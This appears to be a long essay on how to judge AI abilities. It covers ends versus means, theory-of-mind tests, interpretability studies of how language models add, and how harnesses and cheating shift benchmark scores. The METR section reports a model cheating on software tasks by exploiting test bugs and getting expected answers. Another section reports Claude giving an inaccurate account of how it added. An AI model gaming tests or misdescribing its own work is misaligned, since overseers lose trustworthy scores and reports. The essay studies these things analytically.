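The model told to say 57 fails the first part because it says 57 again. If it had instead been told to give a random number between 50 and 60, it might also say 57, but it would probably fail the second part. Evaluators would exclude such outputs and measure how often the model is right in the remaining cases.

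This test takes means into account only in a limited way. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man named Kevin who reliably separates Ming vases from forgeries. If he is separating well-kept vases from damaged ones, and all the forgeries he has seen happen to be damaged, he lacks the ability to detect forgeries in general. But if he had memorised every Ming vase, or if his rule of thumb worked on all vases, they think it would be fair to say he can detect forgeries.

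By the same reasoning, a program with the full table of sums can add numbers of up to ten digits. It passes the first part of the test because replacing 23 with 24 changes its answer, and it passes the second part if it can recognise different ways of asking for a sum. The test is therefore close to the ends-only criterion, since it excludes a means only if that means would fail somewhere in the relevant range.

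Evaluators can take more account of means by choosing a different success condition, the rule for deciding whether an attempt counts as doing the thing tested. Most success conditions concern outputs, so a model succeeds if it prints the right sum. But Harding and Sharadin point out that a success condition can also concern a model's internal states. An evaluator might require the model to represent the two numbers in a certain way or to carry out a certain computation. The program with the full table could then fail even though all its answers were right. Such an evaluator counts the means as part of the end, like the teacher who insists on the two-loop method.

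Harding and Sharadin accept that no test of outputs can distinguish two capabilities that always produce the same behaviour, and that researchers may have to look inside the model to tell them apart. Their account is therefore compatible with either of Millikan's criteria, depending on the success condition.

The account also separates what a model can do from what it usually does. Developers train many models to refuse requests for hate speech. Harding and Sharadin think such a model usually keeps the capability, because it succeeds on the rare occasions when it tries to comply. The account is less convincing if the training works so well that no request, however devious, gets the model to try. Perhaps the model would succeed if it tried, but it seems to have lost the ability, much as Lehrer's man is unable to take a red sweet. Harding and Sharadin suggest they could deal with this case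 by adopting the requirement of Mandelkern and colleagues that some suitable action be practically available. For a language model, they would measure an action's availability by the probability of the outputs that count as performing it.

### Is the calculator part of the model?

To say how a model does something, we also have to decide what counts as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin propose a "fixed point" rule, under which it makes sense to treat a feature as part of the model to the extent that evaluators keep it the same in every evaluation. A feature that they vary is a background condition.

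Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its architecture and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model therefore remains the same model when it runs on different chips, and changing the hardware does not change its capabilities. They count the tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces before the model processes it, as a background condition, because changing it can improve a model's performance on some tasks.

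The rule has more striking consequences for systems that use tools. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic language model as a model plus a harness, code that writes prompts for the model, calls outside tools and keeps track of the task. Suppose a harness sends every sum to a calculator. If evaluators test the model with and without the calculator, the calculator is a background condition. If they always leave it attached, it is part of the system they are testing, and using it is one of the system's own means of adding.

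If evaluators always leave the calculator connected, they are describing the model together with its calculator. That system really can add, but this doesn't give the model alone the ability. Harding and Sharadin accept that where to draw a system's boundary is largely a matter of convention. In their example, a filter blocks every harmful output of a certain kind. The model alone still has the capability to produce such outputs, but the model and filter together lack it. Both statements can be true as long as we say which system we mean.

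The convention can still mislead people who compare systems. If one company always tests its model with a calculator and another never does, both may report that their model can add. A customer who buys the first company's model without the calculator may find that it adds poorly.

### Mechanistic chauvinism

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the mistake of dismissing a model's strategy as not genuinely competent because it differs from the human one. For example, some people would deny that a model can add if it doesn't add as we do.

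In a preprint of the article, Millière and Rathkopf imagine a model that has learned a general algorithm for addition that differs slightly from the one people use. They think it would be wrong to deny that this model can add, especially as it might add better than we do. They would judge its ability by how general and flexible its computations are.

They also argue that if we include physical implementation in the definition of an ability, then by definition a silicon computer can't have any ability that people have. They want whether a computer has a human ability to remain an empirical question, so they compare algorithms and set the hardware aside.

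This is a good argument against defining abilities by their realisers. It is less effective against the view that an ability requires human means, because a computer could in principle follow the same steps as a person. Whether it does is an empirical question. The stronger objection to that view is that human means often seem irrelevant. If a model adds any two numbers correctly, a shopkeeper has no reason to care whether it carries digits.

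Generality might be a better standard. Millière and Rathkopf say in the preprint that a model relying on a giant lookup table of memorised sums wouldn't be competent at addition, because it couldn't apply them to new cases. That is clearly right if the table has gaps. But a table of the sums of all 10²⁰ pairs of numbers with up to ten digits has no gaps in that range, so their conclusion must depend on the model's inability to add longer numbers.

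A child can't add numbers of every length either, since she will run out of paper or patience. Millière and Rathkopf can reply that competence is what a system could do under ideal conditions. With unlimited paper and patience, the child could add longer numbers using the method she already has, while the table would need new entries.

Some abilities cover so few cases that a table can list them all. In noughts and crosses, there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to fill the nine squares with noughts, crosses and blanks. A program could store a good move for every position that can occur, and it would never lose. This program can surely play noughts and crosses, though hardly anyone plays that way. We can't object that its method isn't general, because the table covers every position in the game. So we can object to lookup for lacking generality only when the ability includes cases that aren't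 in the table.

Generality can also conflict with accuracy. The child who believes that 8 and 6 make 15 has a method that applies to numbers of any length, but she gets almost a tenth of sums wrong. A teacher could fix her method by correcting that one belief. The full table is always right but covers only numbers of up to ten digits, and someone who has to add a column of prices this afternoon should use it. Millière and Rathkopf's standard rules out disqualifying a method for being unlike ours, but it doesn't specify how much generality is enough or how to weigh it against mistakes.

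Generality is hard to test because a model can fail on a new case for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf describe work by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank on whether language models are sensitive to grammar. One method is to ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English. Another is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. Models often did better when tested by the second method. Answering a question about grammar is an extra task, and a model may fail at it even if it is sensitive to the grammatical difference.

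People may also get help that models don't. In one study, people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another, but the people had received instructions and training. When Andrew Lampinen later included a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better. The earlier result was therefore poor evidence that the models lacked the ability.

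### Where will Sally look?

The debate over whether an ability requires human means has been especially lively for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel. In a well-known test for children, Sally leaves a sandwich on a table and goes out, and Anne puts it under the couch while Sally is away. Children who say Sally will look on the table seem to understand that she falsely believes the sandwich is still there.

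Michal Kosinski gave language models written tests of this kind and found that GPT-4, a model from 2023, solved 75 per cent of them, about as many as six-year-olds do. According to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), he concluded from such results that we must either accept the tests and credit the models with theory of mind, or deny that the models understand other minds and rethink the tests.

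Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that passing a test can be evidence of an ability in a child but not in a machine. Their example is a test in which a child or an animal has a red dot on its forehead and sees itself in a mirror. If it touches its forehead, researchers conclude that it recognises its reflection. Suppose an engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot passes, but we don't have to conclude that it recognises itself. Nor do we have to reject the test for children, because a child who touches her forehead is unlikely to be following the engineer's rule.

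This is a convincing answer to the dilemma. How much we can learn about a person or a machine from a result depends on how else they might have produced it, and those alternatives differ between children and robots.

Hu and colleagues think much of the dispute over whether language models have theory of mind comes from confusing two questions. One is whether a model gives the same answers as people about what others think, and the other is whether it reaches them by the same computations. Both sides can be right, because most studies that credit models with theory of mind show that the answers match, while most that deny it alter the tests to show that the computations differ.

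One of these alterations changes a story in which Sam reads the label "chocolate" on an unfamiliar bag that contains popcorn. Several models correctly predicted that she would expect chocolate. When researchers added that the bag was transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, the same models still predicted that she would expect chocolate. This suggests that they weren't working out what Sam could see. But Hu and colleagues caution that a model might fail because it can't apply the idea of transparency, rather than because it lacks theory of mind. They also cite a later experiment in which people did worse on altered tests too, though not as badly as the models.

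Hu and colleagues prefer to ask about a system's computations. They argue that nobody could list every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible, just as nobody could list every multiplication. Testing behaviour alone also allows what they call "training away". Developers might add each question that a model gets wrong to its training, as if filling gaps in a multiplication table. This would raise the model's score without changing its method.

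Their preference is difficult to apply because psychologists disagree about how people work out what others think. We may use something like a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and reason backwards from what someone does. We may imagine what we would do in the other person's place, or we may simply read her state of mind from visible cues. If different people rely on different methods, the question of whether a model works as humans do has no single answer. Under the ends-and-means criterion, two people might not even share theory of mind, just as the two shoe-tiers don't share an ability.

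The tests that Hu and colleagues recommend don't require a program to use human computations either. In one, called AGENT, researchers can train a program on scenes in which a character saves effort by taking a bridge over a pit instead of walking around it, then test the program on a scene in which a character goes through a hole in a barrier. To pass, the program needs a method that handles effort well in both scenes, but it doesn't have to be a method people use. In practice this is a test of generality, and Millière and Rathkopf could accept it.

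Hu and colleagues would be mechanistic chauvinists if they inferred that a model's judgements must be unreliable because it doesn't make them as we do. But they can use "theory of mind" as a name for the human computation, and then a model that judges beliefs well by other means lacks theory of mind in that sense. Psychologists often need to know about the computation. Some researchers have proposed replacing human participants in experiments with language models. Lin objects that even when the models' answers match people's, the same mechanism may not have produced them. An experimenter who wanted to find out how people reason might end up studying something else.

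### Capacities to feel

When a program adds, we can compare its answer with the correct sum, but feeling pain doesn't produce a result we can check this way. We can observe only outward markers of pain, such as crying out, guarding a wound or saying that it hurts. These are usually effects of pain, but an actor can produce all of them without feeling any. The ends-only criterion therefore helps us little in deciding whether something can feel.

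In animals, the markers can still be good evidence. An octopus that guards an injured arm hasn't learned to do so from human descriptions of pain. But language models learn from huge numbers of such descriptions, so a model can learn to write what a person in pain would write, whether or not it feels pain. Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews have argued for this reason that a system trained on human text can show the outward markers of feeling without feeling anything.

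The system may still feel something. Passing the test is little evidence either way, as with the robot that touches its forehead. Lin makes the stronger claim that language models experience nothing at all, but defending that claim requires some account of what experience depends on.

Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues look inside an AI system for features that scientific theories associate with consciousness. According to one theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a limited store that makes it available to the rest of the system. Researchers can look for such a store in a program without relying on anything the program writes about itself.

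This avoids the problem of copied markers, but the indicators are only as reliable as the theories behind them. Scientists developed those theories by studying people and other animals, and they still disagree about which is right. The approach also assumes that the right internal organisation could be enough for feeling, whatever the system is made of.

Functionalists accept that assumption. They follow Putnam in treating pain as a functional state, so they think the steps between input and output matter but the material that carries them out doesn't. On their view, a silicon system could feel pain if it went through the right steps.

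On a biological view, a system's material or living processes also matter. In one version, feelings depend on a body keeping itself alive, for instance by maintaining its temperature and energy supply. A computer might go through the same steps as a brain and still feel nothing, just as a computer model of a kidney doesn't filter blood.

The functionalist can reply that, although a simulated kidney doesn't filter blood, a computer that simulates a person adding 478 and 256 and gets 734 has really added them. So the two sides disagree about whether feeling is more like filtering blood or more like adding.

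Millière and Rathkopf's argument about definitions applies to feeling too. Defining feeling as something that only living tissue can do would settle the matter without any evidence. But a defender of the biological view can instead propose it as a hypothesis about what feeling depends on in the animals that have it. This would be hard to test, because the animals we are most confident have feelings are all alive and also have complex nervous systems, so it is difficult to tell which of these matters.

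Suppose engineers built a program that went through the same steps as a hungry octopus's nervous system. A functionalist would expect the program to feel hunger if the octopus does. A defender of the biological view could deny this, because the computer has no body to keep alive and does not need food. Both would agree that a robot octopus that only moved like a hungry one might feel nothing.

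## By what means do AI systems do arithmetic?

To judge whether a program adds by the same means as a person, we need to know what steps the program takes. We can ask the engineers who designed a pocket calculator, but this doesn't work for a neural network. A neural network consists of many simple units called neurons, each of which calculates one number from the numbers it receives. The developers choose the layout, but training sets the strengths of the connections between neurons, adjusting them a little at a time until most of the outputs are right. A network can therefore add correctly without anyone knowing how.

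Researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability study the numbers inside a network to try to find out how it does arithmetic. Addition is convenient to study because they can check every answer and already know several methods to look for.

### Six months after August

Six months after August is February. If we number the months, this is 8 + 6 = 2, because we start again after 12. Mathematicians call this modular addition, here with a modulus of 12.

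We can add 8 and 6 on a 12-hour clock by adding angles. If we space the numbers 1 to 12 evenly around a circle, with 12 at 0°, then 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The angles add up to 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, and 60° is the position of 2.

A network can store a position on a circle as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of the angle. Two formulas from trigonometry then give the coordinates of the sum:

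- cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b
- sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b

The coordinates are (−0.5, −0.87) for 8 and (−1, 0) for 6. The formulas turn these into (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60°.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a small network had learned this method for addition with a modulus of 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

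The network uses five circles. With 113 numbers in order around a single circle, neighbours would be only about 3° apart and easy to confuse. Each of the five circles puts the numbers in a different order, so numbers that are close together on one are usually far apart on others. For each circle, the network scores every possible answer by the cosine of its angle from the sum, and then adds up the scores. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and an answer one too high would score about −2.

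Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation by removing parts of the network's output. Each circle contributes a wave of a particular frequency to the scores. Removing any of the five frequencies made the network much worse, while removing everything else made it slightly better.

Before it learned to add this way, the network had memorised the training pairs and did badly on all the others. It kept getting the training pairs right as its method changed, but Nanda and colleagues could detect the change even on those pairs, because removing the five frequencies did little harm at first and much more later. On those pairs alone, the network kept one ability throughout by the ends-only criterion, but replaced one ability with another by the ends-and-means criterion. Its answers to new pairs revealed the change late, becoming accurate only after the circles were in place.

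### A clock and a pizza

Networks that get every answer right may still use different methods. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared two small networks that added perfectly with a modulus of 59. One used the method just described, which they called the Clock, and the other used a method they called the Pizza.

The Pizza method takes the point midway between the two numbers on the circle. For 8 and 6 on our circle of months, this point is at 210°. Doubling the angle gives 420°, which is the position of 2 again. All pairs that add to 2 have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on. The areas closest to each line look like slices of pizza.

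This method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. Ten and 4 also add up to 2, but their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line. The closer a midpoint is to the centre, the lower the score for the right answer.

| Sum | Steps apart on the circle | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
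| 10 + 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart. They rated each network from 0 to 1, with higher ratings meaning that its scores for correct answers depended less on the distance between the two numbers. The Pizza network was rated 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85. When they left the Pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right and failed completely at certain distances. With all six circles, it got every sum right, because pairs of numbers that were opposite on one circle weren't opposite on another.

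The networks learned different methods because they were designed differently. The Clock method must multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other. A component called attention, which combines information from different positions in the input, can do this. Zhong and colleagues fixed the Pizza network's attention so that it gave every position equal weight. The Pizza method needs only absolute values, which the remaining layers can easily calculate. When the researchers varied the strength of attention across many networks, they found a sharp switch from one method to the other, though some networks may combine the two. Only about a third of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clean circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left those methods for later study.

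The Clock and Pizza networks have the same ability by the ends-only criterion, but seem to have different ones by the ends-and-means criterion. However, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) concluded in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that both designs implement the same algorithm. They compared hundreds of networks and studied all the neurons that represent the numbers in a given way as a group, instead of one by one.

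This is like asking whether the subtraction and division versions of Euclid's algorithm are the same algorithm. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, Zhong and colleagues measured variation within a single method. But distinguishing the two variants could still help predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong.

### A bag of heuristics

Nobody builds a language model specifically to add. It learns some arithmetic while learning to predict text. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, asked whether such models learn a general procedure or memorise answers. They studied four models, concentrating on Llama3-8B, and used three techniques that are common in this field:

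- **Patching** replaces part of the model's internal state with the state from another problem. They gave the model "226 − 68 =" and replaced the output of one component with its output for "21 + 17 =". If the model's answer shifts towards 38, that component matters to the calculation.
- **Probing** trains a simple program to read information from the internal state. Their probe could read the answer accurately only in the later layers, from layer 16 onwards. This shows where the answer is present, but not that the model uses it there.
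- **Ablation** switches off part of the model to see what gets worse. A small effect doesn't prove that the part was idle, since other parts may make up for its loss.

The components found by patching accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance on arithmetic. In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for good results. Most of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One, for example, responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range.

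Enough vague rules can together produce an exact answer. Suppose the problem is 226 − 68, and one neuron boosts numbers from 150 to 180 while another boosts numbers ending in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 get a boost from both. If a third neuron boosts numbers from 140 to 165, only 158 gets a boost from all three, and it is the right answer.

Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a set of rules that each apply to a particular pattern, rather than a general algorithm or remembered answers. To test this, they switched off all the neurons that responded to a given pattern. Average accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell by 29 percentage points from about 95 per cent, and accuracy on other problems fell less. The remaining accuracy also fits their account, because each problem draws on several rules. But they chose the patterns by inspecting the neurons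 themselves, and they acknowledge that the model's categories may differ from theirs.

The problems the model got wrong matched more rules, on average, than the ones it got right, but those rules together gave the correct answer slightly less support.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a seemingly different account. They found that three models represent a number by its position on a kind of helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama3.1-8B 98 per cent.

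Adding 36 and 59 might work like this. On the circle that repeats every 10, each unit is 36°, so 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These add up to 540°, or 180° after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 5, so the answer ends in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, the two angles add up to 342°, the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on this circle, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96, but the first circle would rule those out.

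Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix in GPT-J. They changed the first number in a sum, then replaced the model's internal state for that number with a helix that approximated its state for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by up to 7.21. Restoring the full original state raised it by 8.34, and using a standard statistical summary of the same size as the helix raised it by 6.13. The helix uses only nine numbers while the full state has 4,096, so this is good evidence that the helix captures most of what the model uses to add.

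In GPT-J, layers 14 to 18 combine the helices for the two numbers into a helix for their sum, and later layers turn this into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm. But they couldn't isolate the step in which two helices become one, and they only hypothesize that the model uses trigonometric formulas for it. The Clock and Pizza algorithms differ in that step, so their evidence doesn't establish that GPT-J uses the Clock.

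Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so their accounts can't differ just because the models did. The accounts are partly compatible, since a neuron that responds to answers ending in 8 could take its input from the circle that repeats every 10, and one that responds to a range could take its input from the straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the important neurons in GPT-J with formulas of this kind. When they replaced the neurons' actual inputs with values from the formulas, the model kept about 75 per cent of its performance.

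The teams still disagree about whether this amounts to an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues think that circular representations are only part of a more complex mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark's own results give this view some support for operations other than addition, because the helix did worse than the statistical summary on whole-number division and on multiplying by 1.5. Neither account includes a step for carrying, which is what allows the method taught in school to work on numbers of any length. GPT-J's representation of numbers also changes abruptly at 100.

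### What Claude says about 36 + 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the same sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024. They used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues. Researchers train a second model to imitate parts of the first, using units called features that are easier to interpret than neurons, and then graph how these features influence one another.

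The graph for 36 + 59 had two paths. One estimated the sum, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get something near 92. The other combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get an answer ending in 5. The estimate was off by 3, but this didn't matter because 95 is the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph for this longer prompt showed the same two paths as before. The explanation was partly right, since Claude has memorised sums of single digits, but the researchers found nothing that matched the carrying.

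Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to Claude's training. Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while the same training gave it a way of adding that nobody had described. People can also be wrong about how they do things, like Susie, who wrongly thought her smoking annoyed Joe. So a system's account of its method is weak evidence of its means, even when the method it describes would work. Claude gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation couldn't have been one of the steps. If a model writes out the carrying before it answers, it can use those written steps, and they may then be part of its means.

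Looking for the carried 1 inside the model would test the explanation more directly. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) takes this approach to sums of several numbers. For each column, it uses probes to study how language models represent the total of the digits, the carry from the previous column and the correct digit of the answer.

The evidence about Claude is limited because the graph describes the imitation, which doesn't match the original perfectly, and the method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. So they also changed features in Claude itself. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active when Claude predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal, because 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced it with the feature for adding a 9 and a 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This shows that the feature affects the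 last digit of the year, but not that it does so in the original sum.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the same kinds of features in another model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Some neurons respond to the last digit of a sum and others to the tens digit. Because the study traced the model's own neurons rather than an imitation of the model, its findings are some evidence that the features aren't just a product of Anthropic's method.

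On the ends-only criterion, Claude and a schoolchild who both get two-digit sums right share the ability to add two-digit numbers. If Lindsey and colleagues are right about the two paths, they don't share it on the ends-and-means criterion. Both may know that 6 and 9 make 15, but the child gets the tens by carrying, while Claude gets them from an estimate.

### August again

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using circular representations that suit ordinary decimal numbers, and then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it also represents the months in a circle, so finding such a circle in a model doesn't prove that the model adds by moving around it.

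The model uses the same mechanism to add hours, days of the week and plain numbers. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), which discusses this result, the mechanism consists of 28 neurons in one layer. Adding months and adding plain numbers achieve different ends, so they are different abilities by both of Millikan's criteria. But damaging those neurons would probably impair both.

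All these findings concern models from 2024 or earlier. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that models of different sizes may learn different algorithms, and that models which split numbers into single digits need extra steps. So we can't assume that the strongest models of 2026 add in any of these ways.

### When several explanations fit

Even a thorough study of one network may not narrow the possibilities to a single method. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. One network computed XOR, a function that gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

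There is more than one way to calculate XOR. We could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or we could check whether the first is 1 and the second is 0, and then check the reverse. These methods have different intermediate results. To find out whether a network uses one of them, researchers look for neurons that seem to hold its intermediate results, change those neurons' values, and see whether the output changes as it would if the network used that method.

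Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms on the XOR network, and both passed this test perfectly, each in several different places in the network. When they started from the network instead of the algorithm, they still found many different parts that could calculate XOR perfectly on their own, and each part had several valid interpretations.

It isn't clear how far this applies to language models. Researchers have many more chances to catch a wrong explanation of addition, because there are 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, while XOR has only four possible inputs. But a language model has billions of parameters, with far more places where a wrong explanation might happen to fit, and nobody can check them all.

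Méloux and colleagues discuss the option of accepting any explanation that lets us predict or control what the network does, instead of asking for a unique one. This is reasonable for many purposes, but it leads to an inconsistency when combined with the ends-and-means criterion. Suppose one program calculates XOR by the first method and another by the second, and a network fits both descriptions perfectly. We would have to say that the network has the same ability as each program, although the programs have different abilities. Blass found the same kind of inconsistency when he sorted exam papers.

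We could avoid this by saying that the network has two abilities, but unlike a person who can choose between the two ways of tying a shoelace, the network does exactly the same thing each time and only our description changes. Perhaps a stricter test would favour one description. Méloux and colleagues mention stricter criteria as one option, and another is to require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test.

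## Do test scores change when means are counted?

Evaluators of AI systems usually give a system tasks and count how many it gets right, without examining how it computes its answers. They can also take its means into account, for instance by excluding some successes or by asking the system for the rule behind its answer. Several groups have published scores that show how much difference this makes.

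We can use these scores to test two claims. The first is that results alone are enough to tell us what a system could bring about. The second is that we have to count means to predict how it will do in new conditions.

### Eleven hours or 270 hours

METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks in June. Its usual measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means the time a task takes a person, which METR calculates, according to a review on emptysqua.re, as the geometric mean for people who succeed. A model with a ten-hour horizon therefore has an even chance of completing a task that takes a successful person about ten hours.

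Sol often cheated, and METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In some runs, for example, Sol obtained information about the expected answer instead of working it out.

METR normally marks cheating as failure. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, succeeding honestly in three runs, failing honestly in three and cheating in four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if METR discards the four cheating runs, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. Applying these three rules to Sol's runs gave three very different horizons.

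| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust, and the highest is far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result.)

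Someone who cares only about results need not prefer the 270 hours. If the model has merely found out what the test will check, a person who wants working software still doesn't have it. The passing score was only supposed to be a sign that the software worked, so even the ends-only criterion gives us a reason to call that run a failure. The two criteria disagree about the other kind of cheating, in which the model gets the wanted result by a forbidden method. For example, if a task said to write a program without a certain library and the model used the library, the program might still work perfectly.

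A model that cheats by getting round a test's restrictions also shows an ability to get round restrictions. Anyone who has to keep the model inside a secure system should want to know about every run in which it does this.

As a prediction, the 11.3-hour figure has a different weakness, which is that it assumes Sol can't do the tasks on which it cheated. Nobody knows whether that is true, because Sol didn't do the work honestly on those runs. On Harding and Sharadin's account, only outputs directed at the task are evidence of the capability, so METR should discard the cheating runs. Discarding them gave the widest interval. It may also overstate Sol's ability, because if Sol cheated mainly on tasks it couldn't do, the remaining runs are on tasks it found easier.

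Removing the opportunity to cheat would be better. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it changed or dropped some that models could easily get credit for without doing the work. If Sol could not cheat on the long tasks, METR could simply count how many it completed.

### A player that forgets its reasoning

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player must experiment to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, so it already takes some account of means.

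A model needs a harness to show it each screen and pass on its moves. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses in September 2026. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's reasoning from one request to the next and to condense the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each setting of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

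| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better at the lowest setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it. On the games it solved with both harnesses, the adapter also made it about 3.7 times faster.

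OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already suggested why. It describes a July experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness and 38.3 per cent when OpenAI turned on similar features. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. It could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind the moves. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, Sol began to lose the oldest moves too.

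The adapter could count as one of Astra's means or as part of a larger system that plays the games. Under Harding and Sharadin's fixed-point rule, it is a background condition, since ARC Prize varies it and reports both scores. They add that when the scaffolding around a model becomes especially complex, it makes sense to treat the combination as a new model. The adapter doesn't seem to go that far. It gives the model back its own earlier thinking, in full or condensed, but supplies no information about the games and does none of the playing. This is closer to letting the model keep its memory between steps than to giving it a tool that does part of the work.

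ARC Prize used a third harness that is harder to classify. It let Astra write and run its own code, and for one maze game Astra built programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrol movements. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no such help. Those people had no scratch pad either, but they could remember what they had just been thinking. So the Standard harness, which allows notes but removes the model's earlier reasoning, matches their conditions no better than the adapter does.

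ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it lets people compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and says a future system with general intelligence should be able to manage with it. This is reasonable only if people compare scores from the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. Astra's score on that harness is 62.7 per cent.

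These scores qualify the claim that results alone show what a system could bring about. Sol's low score in July didn't show what Sol could do, because the harness kept Sol from using a means it had elsewhere. A high score proves that a system can do something under the conditions of the test, but a low score may mean only that nobody has found the right conditions. For someone who worries about what Astra could do, the relevant score is therefore 99.9 per cent. A company that plans to run Astra in software that discards its reasoning should expect something closer to the lower score.

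### Right answers from unintended rules

Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a set of fairly easy ARC-style puzzles, with 480 test grids, built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models to state the rule as well as produce the new grid. They judged whether each rule was the one the puzzle's designers intended, an unintended rule that fitted the examples, or a rule that didn't fit them.

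One puzzle shows a row of colours, and the intended rule is to keep the one in the middle. The models received the colours as arbitrary code numbers. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and gave the right answer.

Beger and colleagues report how often each solver got the grid right, and what share of those right answers came with the intended rule. Multiplying the two gives how often the solver got both the grid and the rule right.

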